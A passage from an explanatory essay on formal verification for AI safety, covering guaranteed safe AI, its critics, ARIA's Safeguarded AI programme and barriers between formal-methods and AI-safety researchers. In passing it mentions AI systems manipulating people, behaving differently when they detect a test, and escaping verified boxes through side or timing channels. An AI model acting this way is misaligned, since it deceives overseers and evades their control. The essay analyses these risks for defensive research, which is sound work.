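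4. An AI system could likewise build detailed models of people for its own use, with a proof that these models help it achieve some simpler goal. Nobody would then have to trust the models.

Chlipala gives memory safety as another example. Programmers find it hard to define exactly, but they mainly want it because it lets them reason about each part of a program separately. If they can already prove useful theorems one part at a time, they don't need the definition.

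An engineer can ignore a mistake in the semantics of C if it doesn't affect the top-level theorem, because nobody cares what happens to C itself. But if people are also an internal detail, the theorem protects them only as far as the top-level goal requires. Suppose an AI runs a power grid under a specification that covers only voltage and frequency. Cutting off a hospital might be the easiest way to keep both within limits, and the proof would still hold. Adding a requirement that hospitals keep their supply would fix this case, but it would also bring people's needs back into the specification.

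Chlipala also has a philosophical reason for the proposal. Life has many levels of organization, and it isn't obvious why values should come from individual humans. Chlipala acknowledges that an outcome that is good at one level may look bad from another, which is a reason for humans to want their own level represented. The alternative is to specify that an AI should find out what people want, but such an AI might manipulate them to learn faster, for example by provoking emotions through their social-media feeds. Chlipala concedes that people may not be clever enough to write a specification that avoids modelling humans, but presents the idea as worth trying.

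The suggestion is more convincing for narrow systems. The verified garage-door opener's specification is about keys and messages, and it protects the owner because a person chose it with the owner in mind.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI keeps effects on people in the specification and tries to model them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including every future effect that matters to the specification.
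- **Safety specification:** a statement, in the world model's terms, of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that produces a guarantee that the AI, or one of its outputs, satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

In the notation S ∥ E ⊨ φ, the world model is an ambitious version of E, and φ describes outcomes rather than the system's outputs. The guarantee may be a proof that φ cannot be violated, a proven upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computation.

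Suppose an AI proposes a heating setting for a care home, and the specification requires the temperature to stay between 18 and 26 °C for the next hour. The temperature is now 21 °C. According to the world model, the setting adds 0.10 °C per minute, and the building loses between 0.05 and 0.12 °C per minute, depending on the weather and which windows residents open. Over an hour the temperature can therefore fall by at most 1.2 °C or rise by at most 3 °C. The certificate would state that in every run the world model allows, the temperature stays between 19.8 and 24 °C, which satisfies the specification.

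In the model, the residents can open any window at any time, and the proof covers every choice, so nobody has to predict what they will do. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for people and other systems too complicated to predict. The proof also doesn't depend on how the AI chose the setting, so it doesn't require verifying the AI's weights.

Allowing a wider range of possibilities makes the model safer but the guarantee weaker. If the building can lose 0.20 °C per minute on a freezing day, the temperature could fall to 18 °C in 30 minutes, and a guarantee for the full hour is impossible. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, describes a way round this using a simple backup controller that takes over when necessary. Suppose a gatekeeper program checks the temperature every ten minutes, and the backup heats the room by 0.25 °C per minute, faster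 than the room can cool. The room loses at most 2 °C between checks, even if the AI turns the heating off. If the gatekeeper lets the AI stay in control only when the temperature is at least 20 °C, the room never falls below 18 °C. Ammann points out that the verifier then needs to check only a short time ahead.

All of this depends on the world model, which might omit a broken boiler. Dalrymple and colleagues give a way to allow for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε is one in 100,000, a property proved for a year holds with probability at least about 92%. But someone has to estimate ε from measurements and judgement, because no proof supplies it.

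### Does the problem move into the world model?

Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds thinks researchers would do better to spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether each item would be a problem.

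Andrew Dickson made a similar argument in 2024. A proof applies to a system of symbols with fixed rules, but nobody has complete rules for biology or for human behaviour. Engineers formally checked software for the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, but their result covered bugs in the program, not the landing. Ammann quotes Dickson's conclusion that any guarantees will concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world.

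Both critics use DNA synthesis as their main example. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 that DNA synthesis machines should come with a proof that they cannot produce dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each sequence is safe for humans, and estimated that the biology required would take about a thousand years of progress. Dickson pointed out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson also doubted that anyone could measure a body in enough detail to start such a simulation, since mapping a millionth of a human brain had already produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data.

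Ammann replies that a world model has to be sound, not exact. To guarantee that a room stays below 26 °C, the verifier doesn't need to know its temperature to the nearest hundredth of a degree, or have complete measurements of the starting conditions. This is a good answer for the care home, where the physics is simple and the limits are wide. In biology it is much harder to find limits that are both true and narrow enough to be useful. For example, a model in which any sequence might be dangerous is sound, but a machine that relied on it would have to reject every sequence.

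Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, but a written threat model also makes assumptions explicit, and it is less likely to give readers the impression of a guarantee.

### Narrower specifications

Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's response, denies ever having proposed a system that works out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would make that decision and keep a list of permitted sequences. The proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else:

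G(synthesize(s) → permitted(s))

This has the same form as the payment rule, with the board in place of the account holder. The world model then covers the machine, its software and the ways somebody might tamper with it, but not human bodies.

The critics' broader version also appears in the work of Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Omohundro and Tegmark. In their example, the specification is to reject sequences that could help produce anything harmful to human health, and the world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". Elsewhere they mention the narrower goal of machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens.

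Ammann suggests a specification between the two. To show that a virus can't infect a person, a verifier could check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and prove that no pair would let the virus in. This requires a model of a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. The specification would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they need to enter cells. Ammann says this kind of verification is beyond current capabilities.

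| The machine makes… | What somebody has to model | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| nothing harmful to human health | How any sequence could affect a person | Any error in that model |
| no virus that can enter human cells | How viral proteins interact with the surface of a cell | Other harms, such as a crop disease |
| only sequences on the board's list | The machine, its software and possible tampering | A mistake by the board, or a machine without the lock |

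The last version shifts the problem again, to the board. But biosafety committees already decide which materials a laboratory may handle, whereas nobody can simulate a human body. Even if the list is imperfect, a rogue AI or a criminal would face a real obstacle, because they would also have to persuade the board or find another machine.

Dickson asked how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes combining the proof with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. The theft of attestation keys from Intel processors shows that this is difficult in practice.

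### Designing systems so that they can be verified

Omohundro replies more broadly that engineers can design systems whose safety they can prove, instead of having to verify whatever they are given. Chip makers similarly follow design rules that keep the physics manageable. In the comment on Ammann's response, Omohundro proposes a gatekeeper that lets a powerful AI affect the world only if it supplies a proof that its solution meets the specification, much as Meijer proposes for an agent's plans.

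*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) applies this to software under the name "vericoding". The AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification, and people run the program instead of the AI. Success rates were 82% in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving existing programs correct, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures are from November 2025 and would probably be higher now, given the proofs Claude has since produced for widely used libraries. Tegmark's team was using the method to build a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

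Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but gives two reasons why it can't replace work on the safety of AI itself. First, explicit programs won't match neural networks at the tasks networks do best, so people will keep deploying the networks. Second, a user can easily turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and automatically carrying out the answer. Omohundro's gatekeeper would block such an agent only where every route to a dangerous action goes through the gatekeeper.

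AI systems that talk to people are harder still to specify, since an answer could meet its specification and still influence people harmfully. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then choose only between giving that answer and declining, which conveys at most one bit of information. This would work for a question such as "What is the smallest prime factor of this number?", but there is no single correct letter to Ana's landlord. An AI that can vary its response time could also use the timing to send information. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It is better suited to electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well.

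In another comment on the response, Hatfield-Dodds finds it frustrating that advocates point to well-understood, closed areas when they discuss feasibility, but to the dangers of general AI when they discuss importance. Hatfield-Dodds calls the proposal "vaporware", asks for a demonstration, and argues that monitoring a system for surprises would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee", but a monitor still makes sense alongside a proof that depends on assumptions, as Intel's checks on its own assumptions showed.

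### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to build such a demonstration is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, train AI systems to use those tools, and develop applications in areas such as energy and transport.

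The modelling work includes a type of Petri net. An ordinary Petri net is a diagram of places, tokens and transitions that move tokens between places. In a model of oxygen deliveries, a token representing a lorry might move from "depot" to "road" to "hospital". Three additions make the model more realistic:

- In a coloured net, each token carries data, such as the number of litres on board.
- In a dynamic net, the data can change continuously, so the level in the hospital's tank can fall as patients use the oxygen.
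- In a stochastic net, some events are random, such as how long a journey takes.

Ink & Switch has published an introduction to nets with all three features, and uses them to model an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory.

Suppose the hospital orders more oxygen when 600 litres remain, delivery takes at most five days, and patients use at most 100 litres a day. They use at most 500 litres before the lorry arrives, so the tank never runs dry. If a bad winter can raise use to 130 litres a day, they could use 650 litres in five days, and a verifier would return that case as a counterexample. The verifier won't check what happens if a flood closes the road for two weeks unless somebody has put that possibility in the model.

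The programme has also produced alifib, an experimental proof assistant in which programs are diagrams. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of models. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the team is still building and testing its systems with industrial partners.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, aims for a common foundation for Petri nets, differential equations and other kinds of model. One of its example specifications is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. This resembles Richens and colleagues' definition, with "do nothing" as the default action, so it would have the same difficulty with an agent that forgets to pay the rent.

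In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialized AI systems. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have most of the abilities that part was meant to develop. The £18 million set aside for it went to the tools instead.

ARIA later dropped the second phase of its applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Part of the original aim was to show that developers could offer powerful AI through a verified gatekeeper instead of a general chat service. ARIA now says this aim relied on a mistaken expectation that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Ammann has taken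 over as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser.

As of December 2026, ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with goals that range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. These projects have a better chance of success within the programme's lifetime than those on physical systems, because software has exact rules and a program's specification need not describe human bodies or behaviour. They will provide little evidence about whether anyone can write a good enough world model of a hospital or a power grid. Existing projects on physical systems may continue to their planned end, and Ammann has left open whether to fund another round of applications in 2027.

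## Obstacles to collaboration between formal-methods and AI-safety researchers

ARIA's programme needed people who prove theorems about programs to work with people who study trained models, mostly by experiment, but the two groups have seldom worked together. Advocates of collaboration blame differences in vocabulary and standards of evidence, early promises that sounded impossible, uncertainty about what to ask for, and the effort that proofs take. The available surveys mostly cover formal-methods specialists, so explanations of why most AI-safety researchers don't use formal methods are largely guesswork.

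### Words with several meanings

Dougherty uses "specification" to mean a formula in a logic chosen beforehand, while AI companies often use it to mean a long document in ordinary English, such as a constitution. "Verification" causes similar confusion. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) under "verification", though a formal-methods researcher would call it testing. Researchers who study AI treaties use the word to mean checking that countries keep their promises.

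Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* noted that "safety" can mean type safety in a programming language, an absence of made-up facts in a chatbot, or collision avoidance in an aircraft. They also suggested counting a model as unsafe if it gives the right answer for the wrong reasons, a condition that no property of the model's inputs and outputs can express.

Kumar and Jha argue that the problem goes beyond words. They compared specifications for AI oversight with software engineering, database design and cryptography on four indicators of a mature discipline:

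- a shared vocabulary
- principles of good design
- standards for combining the work of different teams
- governance practices, such as version histories and sign-off

The three older disciplines have all four indicators, while Kumar and Jha enter "None" for AI specifications on each. They list the kinds of system they considered, including agent frameworks, Cedar and published constitutions, but they had no public rules for scoring them and leave a structured survey to a later paper. They say they are reporting what they did not find in this set, and would accept that they were wrong if existing work met the indicators.

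They praise Cedar's formal semantics, its rules for combining policies and its version control, so by their own account Cedar comes close and "None" is an exaggeration. Their reading better supports the narrower claim that no specification language handles a model's behaviour as well as Cedar handles permissions.

The vocabulary can mislead, as one of Kumar and Jha's examples shows. Some models behave differently when they seem to detect a test, and Kumar and Jha attribute this to the lack of a specification that the system could enforce, "behave consistently across contexts". A formal-methods researcher would recognize that specification as a hyperproperty, which no runtime monitor can enforce, so writing it down would help testers but wouldn't stop the behaviour.

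A glossary could clear up much of the confusion, and the workshop's participants sorted their uses of "safety" into three groups in a day. Agreeing on which requirements anyone can state exactly is harder.

### Proof, experiment and argument

*Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), which set out the case for ARIA's programme, reports that fewer than 0.4% of papers at top AI conferences mention keywords related to mathematical proof or similar formal methods. It doesn't list the conferences, years or keywords. Machine-learning papers often contain theorems with proofs, so the search probably used narrower terms than "proof". It would also have missed work published at verification conferences, such as Katz and colleagues' study of ACAS Xu. The figure is reasonable evidence that formal methods were rare in mainstream AI research in 2023, but it doesn't show that AI researchers had considered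 proofs and rejected them.

Dalrymple also argues that benchmarks, the usual form of evidence in AI, rely on statistical assumptions that are sound only for infinitely large test sets. That claim is too strong, because a finite number of trials can put a limit on an error rate if real use resembles the trials. Many AI-safety researchers share formal-methods researchers' doubt that this condition holds, because a model may recognize a test and behave differently.

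*Science of Safe AI* acknowledges that combining the two groups' evidence is difficult. If a verified monitor relies on a model's labels, for instance, the overall guarantee is only as good as the labels' measured accuracy. The workshop's participants worried that insisting on worst-case guarantees throughout could make systems so cautious that they become less safe, as a car might if it braked hard for every pedestrian who could step into the road.

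AI-safety researchers also argue about systems that nobody has built yet, such as a model far more capable than its overseers. A verifier can't do much with such an argument until somebody describes the system exactly.

A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low, can combine these kinds of evidence. The Singapore Consensus treats safety cases as a normal part of AI safety work. A safety case for the payment agent could rely on a proof for the gate, experiments for the fraud detector, and an argument that the experiments resemble real use. Safety cases therefore make the different standards of evidence less of an obstacle to collaboration, as long as each part states its assumptions.

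### The quarrel of 1979

Computer scientists had a similar dispute in the 1970s. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process in which mathematicians explain the proof to colleagues, rephrase it, generalize it and use it elsewhere, which exposes errors. Even then, a faulty proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years. They thought nobody would scrutinize a program's verification this way, since they imagined it running to 20,000 lines for a 300-line program, so people would have to accept it on faith.

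They had three further objections:

- **The informal step:** a requirement starts out informal and a program is formal, so the step from one to the other can't be formal.
- **Change:** real software changes constantly, and they saw no reason to think that a proof would survive even a one-line change.
- **Overconfidence:** the more firmly designers believe that a system can't fail, the worse its failures will be. They called this the "Titanic effect". Their example was Euclid, a language whose designers made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every program to be verified.

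Readers replied in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a collection of letters to the same journal, and several were delighted. Richard Hill, who had ten years' experience with statistical software, could not recall a case where a proof would have been useful. Hill cited a survey of 69 organizations that spent only 17% of their maintenance time on emergency fixes and routine debugging, but 40% on improvements that users wanted, and concluded that programmers needed better ways to avoid wrong specifications more urgently than they needed proofs.

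Lamport, defending verification, compared a programmer who only runs tests to a geometer before Euclid, who could only test a theorem on a few diagrams. Another supporter, who wrote the longest letter, conceded that verification depends on an informal step, since nobody can prove what users want. A verified program might still send somebody a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't rule that out. The supporter had better answers to the other objections. People trust a compiler without reading its output, and could come to trust a verifier in the same way. When a programmer changes one subroutine carefully, the proofs about the others remain valid.

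The tone of the debate was often worse than the arguments. Dijkstra, replying to an earlier version of the paper by De Millo and colleagues, wondered whether its "venom" came from their attachment to the programming language APL. In a later comment on the 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport complained that they had compared sensible engineering with a view of verification held only by its most naive supporters, though he admitted that there were quite a few of them. The paper still divides readers. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) reports that it was to appear in an anthology of 46 classic papers, and that a colleague of the editor had objected to its "polemical overreach".

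Engineers have verified an operating-system kernel, a compiler and much of Intel's processors, contrary to De Millo and colleagues' prediction that a verifier would never pass a real-life program. Intel kept re-running its proofs as the design changed. Nobody needed to read Claude's proofs about open-source libraries, just as programmers don't normally read the machine code a compiler produces.

The informal step and the need for a social process remain, but people now need to read the statements instead of the proofs. Some of the AI-produced results that Xena examined came with Lean code that did not state the paper's main theorem. A colleague who reads the statement can catch this mismatch, which a proof checker cannot detect.

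### Guarantees and layers of defence

Dougherty's newsletter was named after guaranteed safe AI until late 2025, when Dougherty renamed it to refer to securing AI with formal methods. Dougherty still liked the original proposal, but thought it too close to science fiction and expected more benefit from fairly easy, uncontroversial work that nobody was doing. The word "guarantee" was also a poor fit for what Dougherty calls "Swiss cheese", a set of defences with holes in different places.

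Suppose an AI system has three defences, each of which stops 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three are classifiers trained on similar data, a message that gets past one will probably get past the others, and the share could be close to one in ten. A proof is valuable here because it fails for different reasons than a classifier does. A correctly verified gate blocks unapproved payments however the request is worded. The gate ignores the description of a bill, but a classifier might catch a misleading one.

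Dougherty wants to use proofs to strengthen power grids and other infrastructure against attack by an AI that has escaped its developers' control. Another use of proofs is a "box" for AI-written programs that works like Omohundro's gatekeeper. Dougherty accepts that a sufficiently capable AI could probably escape through a side channel, and is betting that AI will become very good at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous. Omohundro has told Dougherty that he would rather try to close the world-specification gap than rely fully on layers of defense.

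The early promises may have reduced trust, but they also seem to have attracted some people, and nobody has measured which effect was larger. Dougherty says that position papers caused problems by denying that proof is only one layer, and Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware". Both already work with formal methods or testing tools, though, and their complaints don't show how many AI-safety researchers the promises put off. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, had co-authors from both groups, including the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the SMT-solver specialist Clark Barrett, and it helped to define ARIA's programme.

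### Knowing what to ask for

Dougherty also thinks that formal-methods researchers overlook AI-security researchers as potential users, and that AI-security researchers don't know how to ask for what they need. A researcher in AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are trying to cause harm, once told Dougherty that their survival plan depended heavily on SSH, a program for secure remote login. The researcher asked whether Dougherty could make sure SSH wasn't broken.

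That is a good request because it names a piece of software with a known job. "Prove that the model isn't plotting against us" gives a verifier nothing to start from. A request that a verifier could act on might be:

No command reaches the server unless the monitor has already approved that exact command, whatever the model writes. This assumes that the operating system keeps the two programs apart.

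It identifies the component, the forbidden event, the attacker's powers and an assumption. Somebody with no training in logic could have written it.

Kumar and Jha give similar examples. In one, an assistant for doctors may recommend a dose only if it cites an approved source and the patient's allergies and other medicines don't rule the drug out. The specification names the committee responsible for it and the people who must sign off on changes, and each decision to block or allow something would record which version of the specification applied. Kumar and Jha argue that subject experts need to be able to write specifications themselves, as analysts write their own database queries in SQL. They are building a prototype for agents that load data into company databases, but have not yet published measurements from it.

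Some questions have no good formal version. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel, who co-founded an autoformalization company, recommends boxing AI with formal methods but says this won't stop a model from teaching somebody to make a chemical weapon. Von Hippel also points out that boxing a model costs more than running it unboxed. The companies that run models have to want a box, and if anyone can download the model, its users have to want one too.

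A shared set of problems would let the two groups cooperate without first agreeing on a philosophy. *Science of Safe AI* calls for benchmarks and competitions covering different kinds of safety. The competition for neural-network verifiers has done this for one narrow field, with problems contributed by researchers who study power grids and aircraft. Nothing comparable seems to exist for AI agents.

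### Few specialists and expensive proofs

*Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) reports on interviews with people who have applied program proofs, and describes the community as relatively small. In a questionnaire, 26 of them reported using automated verifiers and 15 reported using proof assistants, with some overlap possible. Together they listed 27 different tools. An AI-safety researcher looking for help therefore has to find a specialist who knows a suitable tool.

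Even so, cost may not be the main barrier. The *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* covered 31 people at nine American aerospace organizations, including Boeing, NASA and the aviation regulator. The leading barriers were education, tools, and an industrial environment of changing staff, contracts and schedules. The survey was informal, and aerospace has stricter rules than AI, but AI companies surely have changing staff and tight schedules too.

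For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) asked 130 prominent specialists, including three Turing Award winners, 30 questions about research, industry and education, and published 111 of their position statements. The sample is large, but experts in formal methods are a poor source on why other people avoid the subject.

The work that proofs require can deter even firms interested in programming languages, such as the trading firm Jane Street. For 25 years it had little interest in formal methods outside a few special cases such as hardware. Verifying seL4 took about half a day's work for each line of code, which the firm considered too much even for its most critical software. It is now hiring a formal-methods team because AI agents have reduced the work and increased the benefits. The benefits are larger because people have to review a great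 deal of AI-written code, and because agents can use failed proofs to find what to fix. The firm finds that models still need human guidance with complicated proofs.

Jane Street wants reliable software for its own business, so its change of mind is evidence of demand for formal methods but not of collaboration with AI-safety researchers. In the short run, that demand could make it harder for safety projects to hire specialists.

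Anthropic's work with the verification company Theorem is closer to collaboration, because it paired an AI laboratory with proof specialists. But the two sides reused existing fuzz tests, so they had little need to argue about what to specify.

The Singapore Consensus suggests that the wider field is open to more collaboration. It has a short section on proofs and other quantitative guarantees, and its contributors include Jun Sun, one of the developers of AgentSpec. The section describes current methods as neither common nor practical for frontier AI systems, but identifies possible uses in proving properties of AI-written code, the software around a model, and measures to contain it. This is close to Dougherty's position. However, the contributors didn't all agree on how to rank the priorities, and listing a priority doesn't provide funding or staff for it.

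### What cheaper proofs leave

Now that proofs take less work to produce, the objection that verifying any system of useful size takes too much work largely no longer applies. The 1979 complaint that proofs must be redone when programs change is also weaker, since an AI can try to repair a proof after each edit to the code. An AI-safety group with no proof specialist can now attempt projects that once would have taken a team several years, but it still needs someone who can tell whether it is proving the right theorem.

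They help much less with the other obstacles. Suppose a company wants one rule for each of an agent's 40 tools, and each rule takes half a day of discussion between someone who knows the tool and someone who can read the formula. That is 40 person-days, even if the proofs take no time. An AI can draft the formulas, but the two people still have to decide which behaviour is acceptable.

Making proofs easier to produce could also make misplaced trust more common. When a proof took years, its authors had time to argue about the theorem statement, and few people outside the field encountered the result. A company can now publish hundreds of theorems at once, and an AI-safety researcher who sees "formally verified" on a product may have no easy way to find out what was proved. A plain-English version of each theorem and its assumptions, written by someone other than the vendor, would help.
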